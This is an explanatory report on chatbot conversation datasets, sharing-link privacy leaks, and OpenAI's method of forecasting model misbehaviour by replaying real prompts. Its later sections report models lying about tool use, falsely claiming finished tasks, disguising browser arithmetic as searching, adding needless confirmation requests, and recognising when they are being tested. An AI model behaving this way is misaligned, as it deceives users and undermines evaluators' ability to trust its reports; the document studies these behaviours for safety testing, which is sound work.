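WildChat as a whole looks more like Copilot's high-activity users than its low-activity ones. Its divergence from high-activity users was 0.26 for intent and 0.19 for domain, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 from low-activity users. A divergence of zero would mean that the two groups had identical mixes of intents or domains.

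The size of these numbers is hard to judge. The formula gives about 0.08 for the published topic shares of the two low-activity groups, and the square root of that is close to 0.28, so the reported figures are probably square roots, a common variant with a maximum of about 0.83. Based on the published shares, about 32 in every 100 WildChat conversations would have to change topic to match low-activity Copilot users, and about 25 to match high-activity ones.

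| Topic | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity | WildChat, high activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Home and auto | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

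The Allen Institute warned about coding, and programming is indeed almost three times as common among WildChat's low-activity users as among Copilot's. Creative writing is six times as common. Heavy use explains only part of this, because WildChat's occasional users ask for more fiction and code than even Copilot's most active users do. The website and the offer of free access seem to have attracted unusual people, among both occasional and frequent users.

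The comparison probably understates the role of the heaviest users. Gupta and colleagues' storytellers averaged about 770 conversations each, so many would have exceeded the limit of 161, and Hicke and Tomlinson would have discarded them as shared networks. Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot sample is also biased, because its low-activity group contains as many people with ten active days as with one, although one-day users are far more numerous. The typical Copilot user may therefore differ from WildChat even more than the low-activity group does.

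Hicke and Tomlinson are cautious about using hashed IPs to identify users. Misidentified users may be why WildChat's activity groups resemble one another, but they don't affect the overall mix of topics, which differs just as strikingly from Copilot's. The classifier is a bigger weakness for some of the other results. Hicke and Tomlinson also used it to judge whether the chatbot had completed each task, but two human annotators doing the same task had a kappa of only 0.25, partly because they disagreed about conversations in which the user had said little more than "Hi".

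The time periods differ as well. WildChat's part of the comparison runs from spring 2023 to August 2024, while Copilot's runs only from April to September 2024. Usage was changing quickly, in the same direction on both services but from very different starting points. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of Copilot conversations to 49% over the six months, while requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12%. In WildChat, lookups fell from 32% to 17% and text generation rose from 23% to 55%.

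Bing Copilot is also not a neutral baseline, because it sits beside a search box and some of its users type "facebook" simply to reach Facebook. Comparing WildChat with ChatGPT or Claude might show a smaller gap, or a gap in other topics. The results show that WildChat differs greatly from one mainstream service, which is enough to rule out using it as an unadjusted sample of all chatbot users. Measuring how well it predicts a model's failures in ChatGPT would require OpenAI's private logs.

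Hicke and Tomlinson found little sign that individual Copilot users come to resemble heavy users with practice, as they would need to if WildChat were defended on the grounds that its users were simply early. People who became heavy Copilot users behaved differently from the start, and the complexity of a user's messages rose by only 6 to 10% over their time on the service. Across all users, the changes were about three times as large, and the differences between low- and high-activity users were about ten times as large. Copilot's overall mix moved towards that of its heavy users because newcomers arrived with different habits. If that continued after 2024, the gap with WildChat may have narrowed, but this can't be determined from these data.

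### What WildBench keeps and what it leaves out

WildBench takes its test questions from a selection of WildChat conversations, so they represent an even narrower group of people than WildChat's users. Zhao and colleagues withheld 14,743 conversations from the public release for the benchmark, so that developers who train on WildChat don't also train on the test. But people often revise a prompt in a new chat, so the public release may well contain near-copies of test questions.

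The 1,024 tasks that passed Lin and colleagues' filters come from at most 7% of the reserved conversations. Each filter makes sense for a test meant to separate good models from better ones. Together, they exclude the half of WildChat that is not in English and most of the kind of quick factual questions that made up half or more of Copilot's traffic. WildChat already had too few of these questions, and the filters against short and easy queries remove more. The limit of one conversation per device instead reduces an imbalance in WildChat, because it keeps the storytellers from taking up as much of the benchmark as they do of the log.

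A model can therefore get much better at what most people ask for without scoring higher on WildBench. Suh and colleagues cite a strong correlation between WildBench scores and Chatbot Arena ratings (an r² of 0.94), but Chatbot Arena's raters are also self-selected volunteers. Their own experiment is a better check because it tested the same models on WildBench and with 283 recruited participants.

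One study tested whether an assistant learns more from practising with realistic simulated users. The researchers trained one copy of a small model in conversations with an ordinary language model told to play a human, and a second copy in conversations with a model they had trained on the messages of real WildChat users. The training was otherwise the same. On WildBench, three LLM judges decided which assistant met more of the items on each task's checklist. In a user study, participants talked to the assistants and chose the one they preferred.

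| Comparison (win rate of the first) | WildBench | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play-trained vs original | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| WildChat-trained vs original | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| WildChat-trained vs role-play-trained | 63.9% | 57.3% |

The participants' choices broadly support WildBench's ranking of the assistants, but WildBench exaggerated the differences. The first row matters most to a developer, because WildBench showed a clear improvement where the participants had almost no preference. One possible reason is that both copies were trained on goals taken from WildChat, which are similar to the requests in WildBench. The judges' scores may also reflect differences on checklist items that people don't care about. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

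The WildChat-trained assistant's lead over the role-play-trained one also depended on the type of task. On WildBench, it met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items in creative writing, 11.8 more in role-play and 10.2 more in editing, but showed no significant advantage in mathematics or coding. Its overall lead would have been smaller on a benchmark drawn from a log with fewer requests for creative writing and role-play.

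## ShareGPT and ShareChat: conversations that users chose to share

WildChat's users agreed to publication before they typed anything. Other datasets contain conversations that people had already put online, usually to show someone what a chatbot had written.

Most chatbots now have a share button. It saves a copy of the conversation at its own web address, and anyone with the link can read it. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that the link gives no access to the rest of the user's account. Nobody could guess the address, so the page stays private in practice until the link appears where a search engine or web archive can find it. After that, strangers can read the page, and researchers can collect thousands of pages like it.

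### ShareGPT's missing records

In ChatGPT's first days, people shared conversations as screenshots. In December 2022, developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston released ShareGPT, a browser extension that turned conversations into sharable links. People used it more than 4,500 times within days, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022).

ShareGPT's documentation invited people to share their "wildest" conversations. One click copied the open chat and a thumbnail of the user's profile picture to a public database and returned a link. Anyone could also read the database in bulk through an API, which listed 50 conversations at a time, with the most viewed first unless the caller asked for the newest.

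Developers soon used ShareGPT for training data. In March 2023, the Vicuna Team (2023) trained the first Vicuna on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, after filtering out some inappropriate or low-quality ones. The team had no plan to release its copy of the data. Through Vicuna's replies, ShareGPT's users also had some influence on LMSYS-Chat-1M. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of ripping off OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023), a news report also in March 2023 alleged that Google had trained its Bard chatbot on ShareGPT data, which Google denied.

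There are two public copies of the ShareGPT data, with about 52,000 and 90,000 conversations. The description that accompanies them, *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, names no curators but credits an anonymous user of the web forum 4chan, who "allegedly" scraped the conversations through the API before it shut down. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that ShareGPT had gathered over 400,000 conversations by then, so the larger copy holds less than a quarter of them.

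Nobody recorded how the scraper chose that quarter. Someone who worked through the default listing would have collected the most viewed conversations first, so the copy would favour popular ones. The API supplied each conversation's date and number of views, which could have shown whether this happened, but the public copy has only an ID and the text. Users of the data also can't tell whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a given answer.

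The card puts the data under CC0, a notice that the owner of a work gives up all rights in it. Its author argues that American law does not protect machine-written text and that OpenAI's terms do not bind people who get the data elsewhere. That argument does not cover what users wrote, and an anonymous scraper cannot give up their rights. The author also expected the data to contain little personal information because ChatGPT warns users not to enter any, but did not check.

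### How ShareChat found and cleaned its conversations

Much more is known about ShareChat, which a team at Indiana University released in December 2025. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for addresses that matched the share links of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. An automated browser then opened each page, expanded hidden parts such as Claude's reasoning, and saved the contents.

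The conversations run from April 2023 to October 2025, but Gemini's begin in April 2024 and Grok's in December 2024. The team has no dates for Claude's. Comparing Grok with ChatGPT therefore partly means comparing 2025 with earlier years.

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat recorded plain text from general-purpose chat pages. ShareChat draws on commercial products and also keeps the sources that Perplexity and Grok cited, the reasoning that Grok and Claude displayed, Claude's code files, and the time of each message for ChatGPT and Grok. However, when Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, searched Perplexity's answers for wording that referred to a source, the release contained no source in 39.8% of those cases. Yan and colleagues could count users only for Perplexity, where 4,763 people account for 17,305 conversations, so evaluators can't limit how much one person contributes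 on the other platforms.

Yan and colleagues analysed 142,808 conversations, but the release that Biswas and Lin downloaded on 1 August 2026 has 129,584.

| Platform | Analysed by Yan and colleagues | Release of August 2026 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 94,086 | 92% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 14,612 | 84% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 13,149 | 91% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 6,826 | 92% |
| Claude | 946 | 911 | 96% |
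| Total | 142,808 | 129,584 | 91% |

The release is smaller mainly because of a privacy measure. Yan and colleagues removed personal details with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that can recognise names in only 11 languages, so they dropped every conversation that was not mostly in one of these. This excluded conversations mostly in Korean, Arabic or Hindi. The paper's figure of 95 languages therefore describes the conversations the team analysed, not the released ones. Of the analysed conversations, 62% were in English and 18% in Japanese.

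Presidio replaced names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links with the same marker. This protects people but makes some prompts unusable for testing, since a model can't summarise a web page whose address is missing.

To check the results, the team used a language model to search all 1.3 million messages for remaining personal details. It flagged about 63,500 of them, or 4.9%. People then reviewed a sample of 50 flagged entries and found that only 3.7% of the flags were correct. At that rate, about 2,350 of the flagged messages would still contain personal details. The number the model missed is unknown because nobody reviewed a sample of the messages it didn't flag.

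ShareChat's platform mix is weak evidence of which chatbots people use. ChatGPT makes up 73% of the release and Claude 0.7%, but these shares depend partly on which links the Wayback Machine had. A successor called *sharetrawl* also searches code repositories, forums and social media. In September 2026 it had 244,484 conversations, of which 47% were from ChatGPT, 33% from Grok and 3% from Claude. Some of the difference in shares may reflect changing habits, because sharetrawl covers most of 2026 as well. The platforms also attract different requests. Yan and colleagues classed 34% of messages to ChatGPT as seeking information, compared with 63% of those to Perplexity.

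### What sharing selects for

These datasets contain only conversations that someone thought worth showing to another person, so they probably underrepresent failures, dull tasks and sensitive matters. The maintainer of *sharetrawl* warns that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

Modest differences in how often users share successes and failures can distort the failure rate in shared conversations. Suppose a chatbot fails in 20% of all conversations, and users share 2% of the successes but only 1% of the failures. Failures would then make up 11% of the shared conversations. If users found the failures funny and shared 4% of them, the figure would be 33%, even though the chatbot still failed in 20% of all conversations.

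The same problem affects comparisons between products. An AI grader flagged 10.4% of the Grok conversations in *sharetrawl* as harmful, compared with 4.1% of the ChatGPT conversations. Grok may behave worse, or its users may be more inclined to share its worst behaviour.

Yan and colleagues see signs of self-selection in ShareChat's low toxicity. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of its user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. But LMSYS-Chat-1M's rate was almost as low, at 3.08%, even though its users did not choose which conversations to release. WildChat's high rate may have more to do with people who went there for forbidden content. ShareChat's conversations are also longer, averaging 4.6 turns to LMSYS's 2.0, and 6.8% of them contain a flagged user message, while the tool flagged 5.4% of LMSYS conversations. The comparison is rough because the tool's version may have differed,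 but it gives little support to the idea that sharers held back offensive chats.

Biswas and Lin used a language model to label how users replied when a chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that the user could check. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 30.3% of these exchanges in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. If people mostly hid conversations that went badly, we would expect the rate to be lower in ShareChat.

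This test is weak, however, because the WildChat sample covers only American users of ChatGPT, and a user who disputes an answer may be wrong. ShareChat's conversations are also longer, and disputes tend to continue. Across both datasets, users who had just disputed an answer disputed the next one 35% of the time, compared with 10% after accepting one. A few long arguments can therefore raise the average, and people may be more likely to share a conversation if it contains an argument with the chatbot.

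Yan and colleagues' analysis shows that the shared conversations include some failures. A small language model judged that ChatGPT had fully met 83% of its users' aims and Perplexity 67%. There is no matching figure for unshared conversations. No one has tested whether dull tasks are missing either, though a person who gets a working spreadsheet formula has little reason to share it. A direct test would compare the same users' shared and unshared chats, but only the chatbot companies have both.

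Yan and colleagues argue that collecting conversations users chose to share afterwards has an advantage over WildChat, because people behave more naturally when they don't know they are being studied. This applies to someone who decides to share only at the end, but less to someone who set out to produce a "wild" conversation for an audience.

### Links meant for one person

In 2025 it became clear that many people who made share links had not meant to publish anything. That June, users of Meta's AI app posted conversations to a public feed, seemingly by accident (Axios, *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026), but Meta kept the feed.

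ChatGPT's case followed in the summer. Its sharing window had an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note about web searches below it. In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, Willison (2025) argues that ticking the box showed little about what users wanted, because they had to understand that a page can be open to anyone with the link yet absent from search engines, and many people click through such windows without reading them. In *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, Morris (2025) reports that after journalists found thousands of these chats on Google, OpenAI removed the option and worked to have the pages taken out of search results. Estimates of the number of chats range from 4,500 to almost 100,000.

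Grok's share button came with no such warning. Nolan (2025) reports in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats by August 2025. The chats included medical and psychological questions and at least one password. Two users Forbes contacted had not known their chats were public. Nolan's article mentions no change to the button.

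Claude had a similar problem in 2025, and again in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that returned a long list of shared chats. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys, as Nolan (2026) writes in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*. Anthropic replied that it gives search engines no directory of chats, and that the links are not discoverable unless people share them. The chats soon disappeared from Google, but many pages still opened for anyone with the link. *Think before you link*, a note on the case by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that copies were already in archives.

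ShareChat's links came from an archive, so removing a page from Google's search results would not have kept it out of the dataset. Sensitive conversations may therefore be more common in ShareChat than one would expect from people who knew they were publishing. Their number is hard to estimate because the dataset's 14,415 Grok conversations equal less than 4% of the number that search engines had indexed.

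Yan and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and collected only pages that anyone could open. Their licence forbids commercial use and attempts to identify people. Even with these safeguards, someone who sends a friend a link has not agreed to take part in research.

The maintainer of *sharetrawl* accepts removal requests and erases earlier versions of the dataset when a conversation is removed. To request removal, people must first find out that their conversation is in the dataset, then post the chat's address on the dataset's discussion page. This may draw attention to the conversation they want to hide.

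### ShareLM: donating by default

ShareLM, a browser extension from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, asks users in advance to accept terms stating that their conversations will become public. A banner above every supported chat page shows that the extension is recording and has a button to stop it. Each conversation stays on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can reread, rate or delete it. The extension then sends it to the researchers, whose software removes names and other details before publication.

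ShareLM collects conversations unless users choose to hide them, so it should include routine requests and failures more often than datasets built from share buttons, which contain only conversations that people wanted to show someone. Donors can also give their age, country and gender, and each has a random ID that links their conversations. The remaining bias comes mostly from who installs the extension and what people avoid typing while the banner is visible.

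In mid-2026 the store page for the *ShareLM* plugin showed only 20 users. But the ShareLM collection has over 2.3 million conversations, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues combined the donations with existing datasets, including WildChat and conversations from Chatbot Arena. A result from ShareLM may therefore have little to do with donated chats. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues drew conversations from both ShareLM and WildChat to test whether models need to see their own earlier replies. Anyone who combines the two has to use ShareLM's record of sources to filter out WildChat conversations, or some may be counted twice.

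## Private company logs, and how well WildChat predicts them

A chatbot company collects logs through ordinary use, without having to attract people to a special site or wait for them to press a share button. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week. That is about 1.8 million messages a minute, whereas WildChat took more than two years to gather 4.7 million conversations.

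Company logs also hold details that public ones lack. Most users log in, so OpenAI can link a conversation to an account, with its sign-up date, country, subscription plan and, if the user gave one, an age. The logs include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which OpenAI does not release in raw form. Chatterji and colleagues used sign-up dates to show that work-related messages fell from 47% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 27% a year later mostly because people who had already joined changed how they used it. But Hicke and Tomlinson found that newcomers drove the changes in use on Bing Copilot.

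### What company studies leave out

OpenAI's researchers study only part of this traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI train on their data. They left out Temporary Chats (for conversations that users don't want in their history), chats by OpenAI's own staff, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies' software calls the models. They also dropped conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They describe their results as most representative of "this filtered slice of production traffic".

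Chatterji and colleagues made similar exclusions and also dropped logged-out users, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts.

Some of these choices probably exclude the conversations that matter most for safety. Someone who opts out of training, uses Temporary Chat or deletes a conversation may well have discussed something sensitive, and banned accounts are an obvious place to look for misuse. Leaving out the API also affects how common ordinary topics appear to be. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to coding tools that use the API. Their finding that programming makes up only 4.2% of messages therefore describes consumer ChatGPT, not the use of OpenAI's models as a whole.

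### Published totals from unpublished chats

Companies rarely let outsiders read their chat logs, but some publish totals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to produce such totals. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a second model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards any group from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

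When Clio sorted a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans in October 2024, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10%. To check Clio's accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. Real conversations may be harder to sort. People compared 100 randomly chosen real conversations with their summaries and judged 93% of the summaries accurate. The errors were mostly in long conversations that covered several topics.

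The rule about group size protects users but also hides rare events, since a single case of extreme misuse will never form a group, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without this rule and can trace the results to accounts. They found and banned networks of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam and sexual role-play. Company logs therefore contain templated prompts too, though companies can identify the senders more easily than WildChat's makers can.

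Totals also depend on whether researchers count conversations or messages. Tamkin and colleagues sampled whole conversations for some analyses and single answers for others. Sampling single answers gives long conversations more weight. In a log with ten one-message conversations about recipes and one ten-message conversation about code, code makes up 9% of conversations but half of the messages.

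Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT by sampling about 1.1 million conversations and taking one message from each. Software removed personal details, and a small OpenAI model labelled each message by topic, by purpose and by whether it concerned paid work. Nobody on the team read the ChatGPT messages, so they checked the model's labels against people's on WildChat conversations. They released the labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, along with the instructions for every classifier except the one that judges whether users seem satisfied.

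Outsiders can therefore check how well most of the classifiers work on WildChat, but not whether OpenAI's totals for ChatGPT are right. A classifier that does well on one log may do worse on another with a different mix of requests. The published instructions are still useful for studying other data. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies them to Australian conversations in WildChat. Another study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applies OpenAI's 24 topics to conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It also groups the conversations without any company's categories, and this second method revealed uses specific to each country.

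### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Topic totals don't tell a developer how often the next model will misbehave. For that, Williams and colleagues use a method they call deployment simulation:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to that message, deleting everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in an environment that resembles ChatGPT as closely as possible.
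3. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, which the team can add to its list.
4. An LLM judge with fixed instructions labels each answer for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of answers with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

The earlier turns in each conversation still come from an older model, a problem that also affects WildBench. It should matter less here because the older model is usually the new one's immediate predecessor. The simulation also stops after one answer, so it can't show how people would react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

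The main test was on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the others involved deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from GPT-5.2's traffic, then compared the results with about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. They publicly registered their forecasts before the release and revised them in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the real rates.

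The following rates, from Williams and colleagues, are cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
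| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) usually measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. The median error across the GPT-5 series was 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools was almost exactly right, even though the rate had tripled.

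The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as if it were searching for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. A developer who trusted it would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

### Two simpler forecasts

The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The team had predicted that its simulation would beat this "previous-rate" baseline. To compare the two, they scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If the judge finds K cases in N answers and the forecast rate was p, then:

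score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than the baseline's, and the test did not support the prediction (p = 0.66).

This score gives the most weight to common kinds of misbehaviour, so one or two categories can decide the outcome. The simulation did worse than the baseline overall, but would have beaten it if fabricated facts were excluded. It gained almost as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, so excluding lying about tools would have widened its deficit. After seeing the results, the team corrected a copying error that had made the baseline look worse than it was. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The simulation had not shown a significant advantage before the correction either.

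The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer cannot know for certain before a release which rates will change, so it cannot simply use the simulation for those categories and the old rates for the rest.

The simulation more easily beat OpenAI's existing safety tests, called "Challenging Prompts", which are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of a type of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the test prompts, so the test could not predict a direction.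 The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The team had also registered a prediction that the simulation would estimate GPT-5.4's rates better than Challenging Prompts would. The April forecasts clearly supported this (p = 0.006). The team then found a mistake that had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse, and correcting it left much weaker support for the prediction (p = 0.047). Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the corrected result as confirmation.

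### Errors from the prompts and from the test environment

A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the test environment differs from the real ChatGPT. To separate the two, the team ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own traffic. If F is the original forecast, S the rate in the second simulation and R the actual rate, then:

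F / R = (F / S) × (S / R)

The first ratio on the right compares two sets of prompts with the model and environment held constant. The second compares the test environment with the real one for the same period. The two errors can partly cancel, for example if older prompts make the forecast too high and the test environment makes it too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the answers, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed it.

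Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, websites and programs outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to real tools could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A GPT-5.4-based judge had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the tool-simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A text-only chat log would include almost none of these resources.

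OpenAI now uses the method in its safety testing. It used recent GPT-5.4 traffic to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce harmful content. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious warning signs as with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

### Whether models can tell it is a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with real users. Using prompts from real conversations greatly reduces this risk. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The model classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of transcripts from six groups of conventional tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

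The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2's chain of thought included reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading its work. This happened in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% and 76% in the two groups of tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour. A test that usually makes a model suspicious is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

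When GPT-5.2 misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with a school assignment. Many users in logs like LMSYS-Chat-1M came to test models, so models would probably misclassify those conversations as tests more often than they misclassify ChatGPT conversations.

### Replacing private prompts with WildChat

Independent researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. They picked 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these answers with those in each model's real traffic.

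| Measure | Recent private prompts | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the predicted rate | 1.75-fold | 2.44-fold |

WildChat was clearly worse, but its average error was below threefold in most categories. It correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but not good enough to choose between two similar models.

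OpenAI's judge normally reads the model's chain of thought to check for deception, but outsiders can't see it. When the team hid it from the judge, the average error for these categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The difference was not statistically significant, though a few categories may depend heavily on the chain of thought.

A separate analysis in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and used 19 categories, so its numbers differ from those above. WildChat's rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. Within each category, WildChat's ranking of the models from best to worst agreed moderately well with the real ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.57.

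Sheahan and Carroll identify six categories, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, that matter most when a model acts as an agent. They report that raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. But they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across a group of eight categories that includes all six. The two figures must come from different ways of averaging, and a few extreme misses probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. Using a second measure that allows for chance in small counts, they also found significantly larger errors in the agentic categories.

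### Why an unrepresentative log can still be informative

WildChat's users ask for far more fiction than most people do, so it may seem surprising that their prompts predict anything about ChatGPT. Like an overall win rate, a model's overall failure rate weights the rate for each type of request (f) by that type's share of the log (s):

overall rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₖfₖ

Suppose that creative writing makes up 20% of a public log and 4% of a private one, and that a model fails on 30 in 100,000 creative requests and 10 in 100,000 others. Its overall failure rate is 14 per 100,000 in the public log and 10.8 in the private one. The share of creative writing differs by a factor of five, but the failure rate differs by a factor of only 1.3, because most failures in both logs occur on other requests.

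If the model failed only on creative requests, the rates would be 6 and 1.2, a fivefold error. Provided the model fails equally often on the same type of request in both logs, the error can't exceed the largest factor by which any type's share differs between them. This limit doesn't hold if the public log is missing a type of request entirely. That may be why WildChat predicts agentic categories so badly, since its conversations are short and include almost no tool use.

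The condition about equal failure rates will not hold exactly. For example, two logs might have the same share of fiction, but if one contained much more erotica, the model would produce more sexual content in that log.

The correlation of 0.65 is also less useful for comparing models than it looks. Some categories are far more common than others. With GPT-5.4, fabricated facts were 70 times as common as extremism. A method can achieve a good correlation by getting these large differences roughly right, even if it misses most of the changes between models. Those changes are usually small compared with WildChat's errors. Only six of the 20 categories changed by more than a factor of 2.44 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. WildChat can still put two models in the right order if it overstates both by a similar amount, but its 63.9% accuracy suggests that it often gets the order wrong.

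### How prompts age

WildChat's prompts were also two to three years older than the traffic they were supposed to predict, and ChatGPT's use changed quickly even within one year. Chatterji and colleagues found that between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24% and requests involving images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%. Judging by these shares, at least 19 in every 100 messages would have to change topic to turn the July 2024 mix into the July 2025 mix.

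Misbehaviour rates can change even faster. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. Updates to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain some of this, but the team concluded that using only the most recent prompts would probably have been better.

The WildChat test can't show how much of the extra error comes from the prompts' age and how much from the unusual people who wrote them. A new collection from a site like WildChat's would help separate the two. It would also need to include newer uses, because about 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

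### Failures too rare to find

Even a perfectly representative log would miss rare failures if the sample were too small. If a failure happens with probability p in each conversation, the chance of avoiding it in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure happens in a fraction p of conversations, a random sample of n conversations has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it, (1 − p)ⁿ must be 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. A random sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations will therefore probably include any given failure that happens in at least 0.003% of conversations, or about one in 33,000.

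Seeing a failure once is not enough to measure how common it is. GPT-5.4's extremism rate was 4.6 per 100,000 answers. If that were the true rate, a sample of 100,000 answers would usually contain one to nine cases. Some of WildChat's error in the rarest categories is therefore due to chance.

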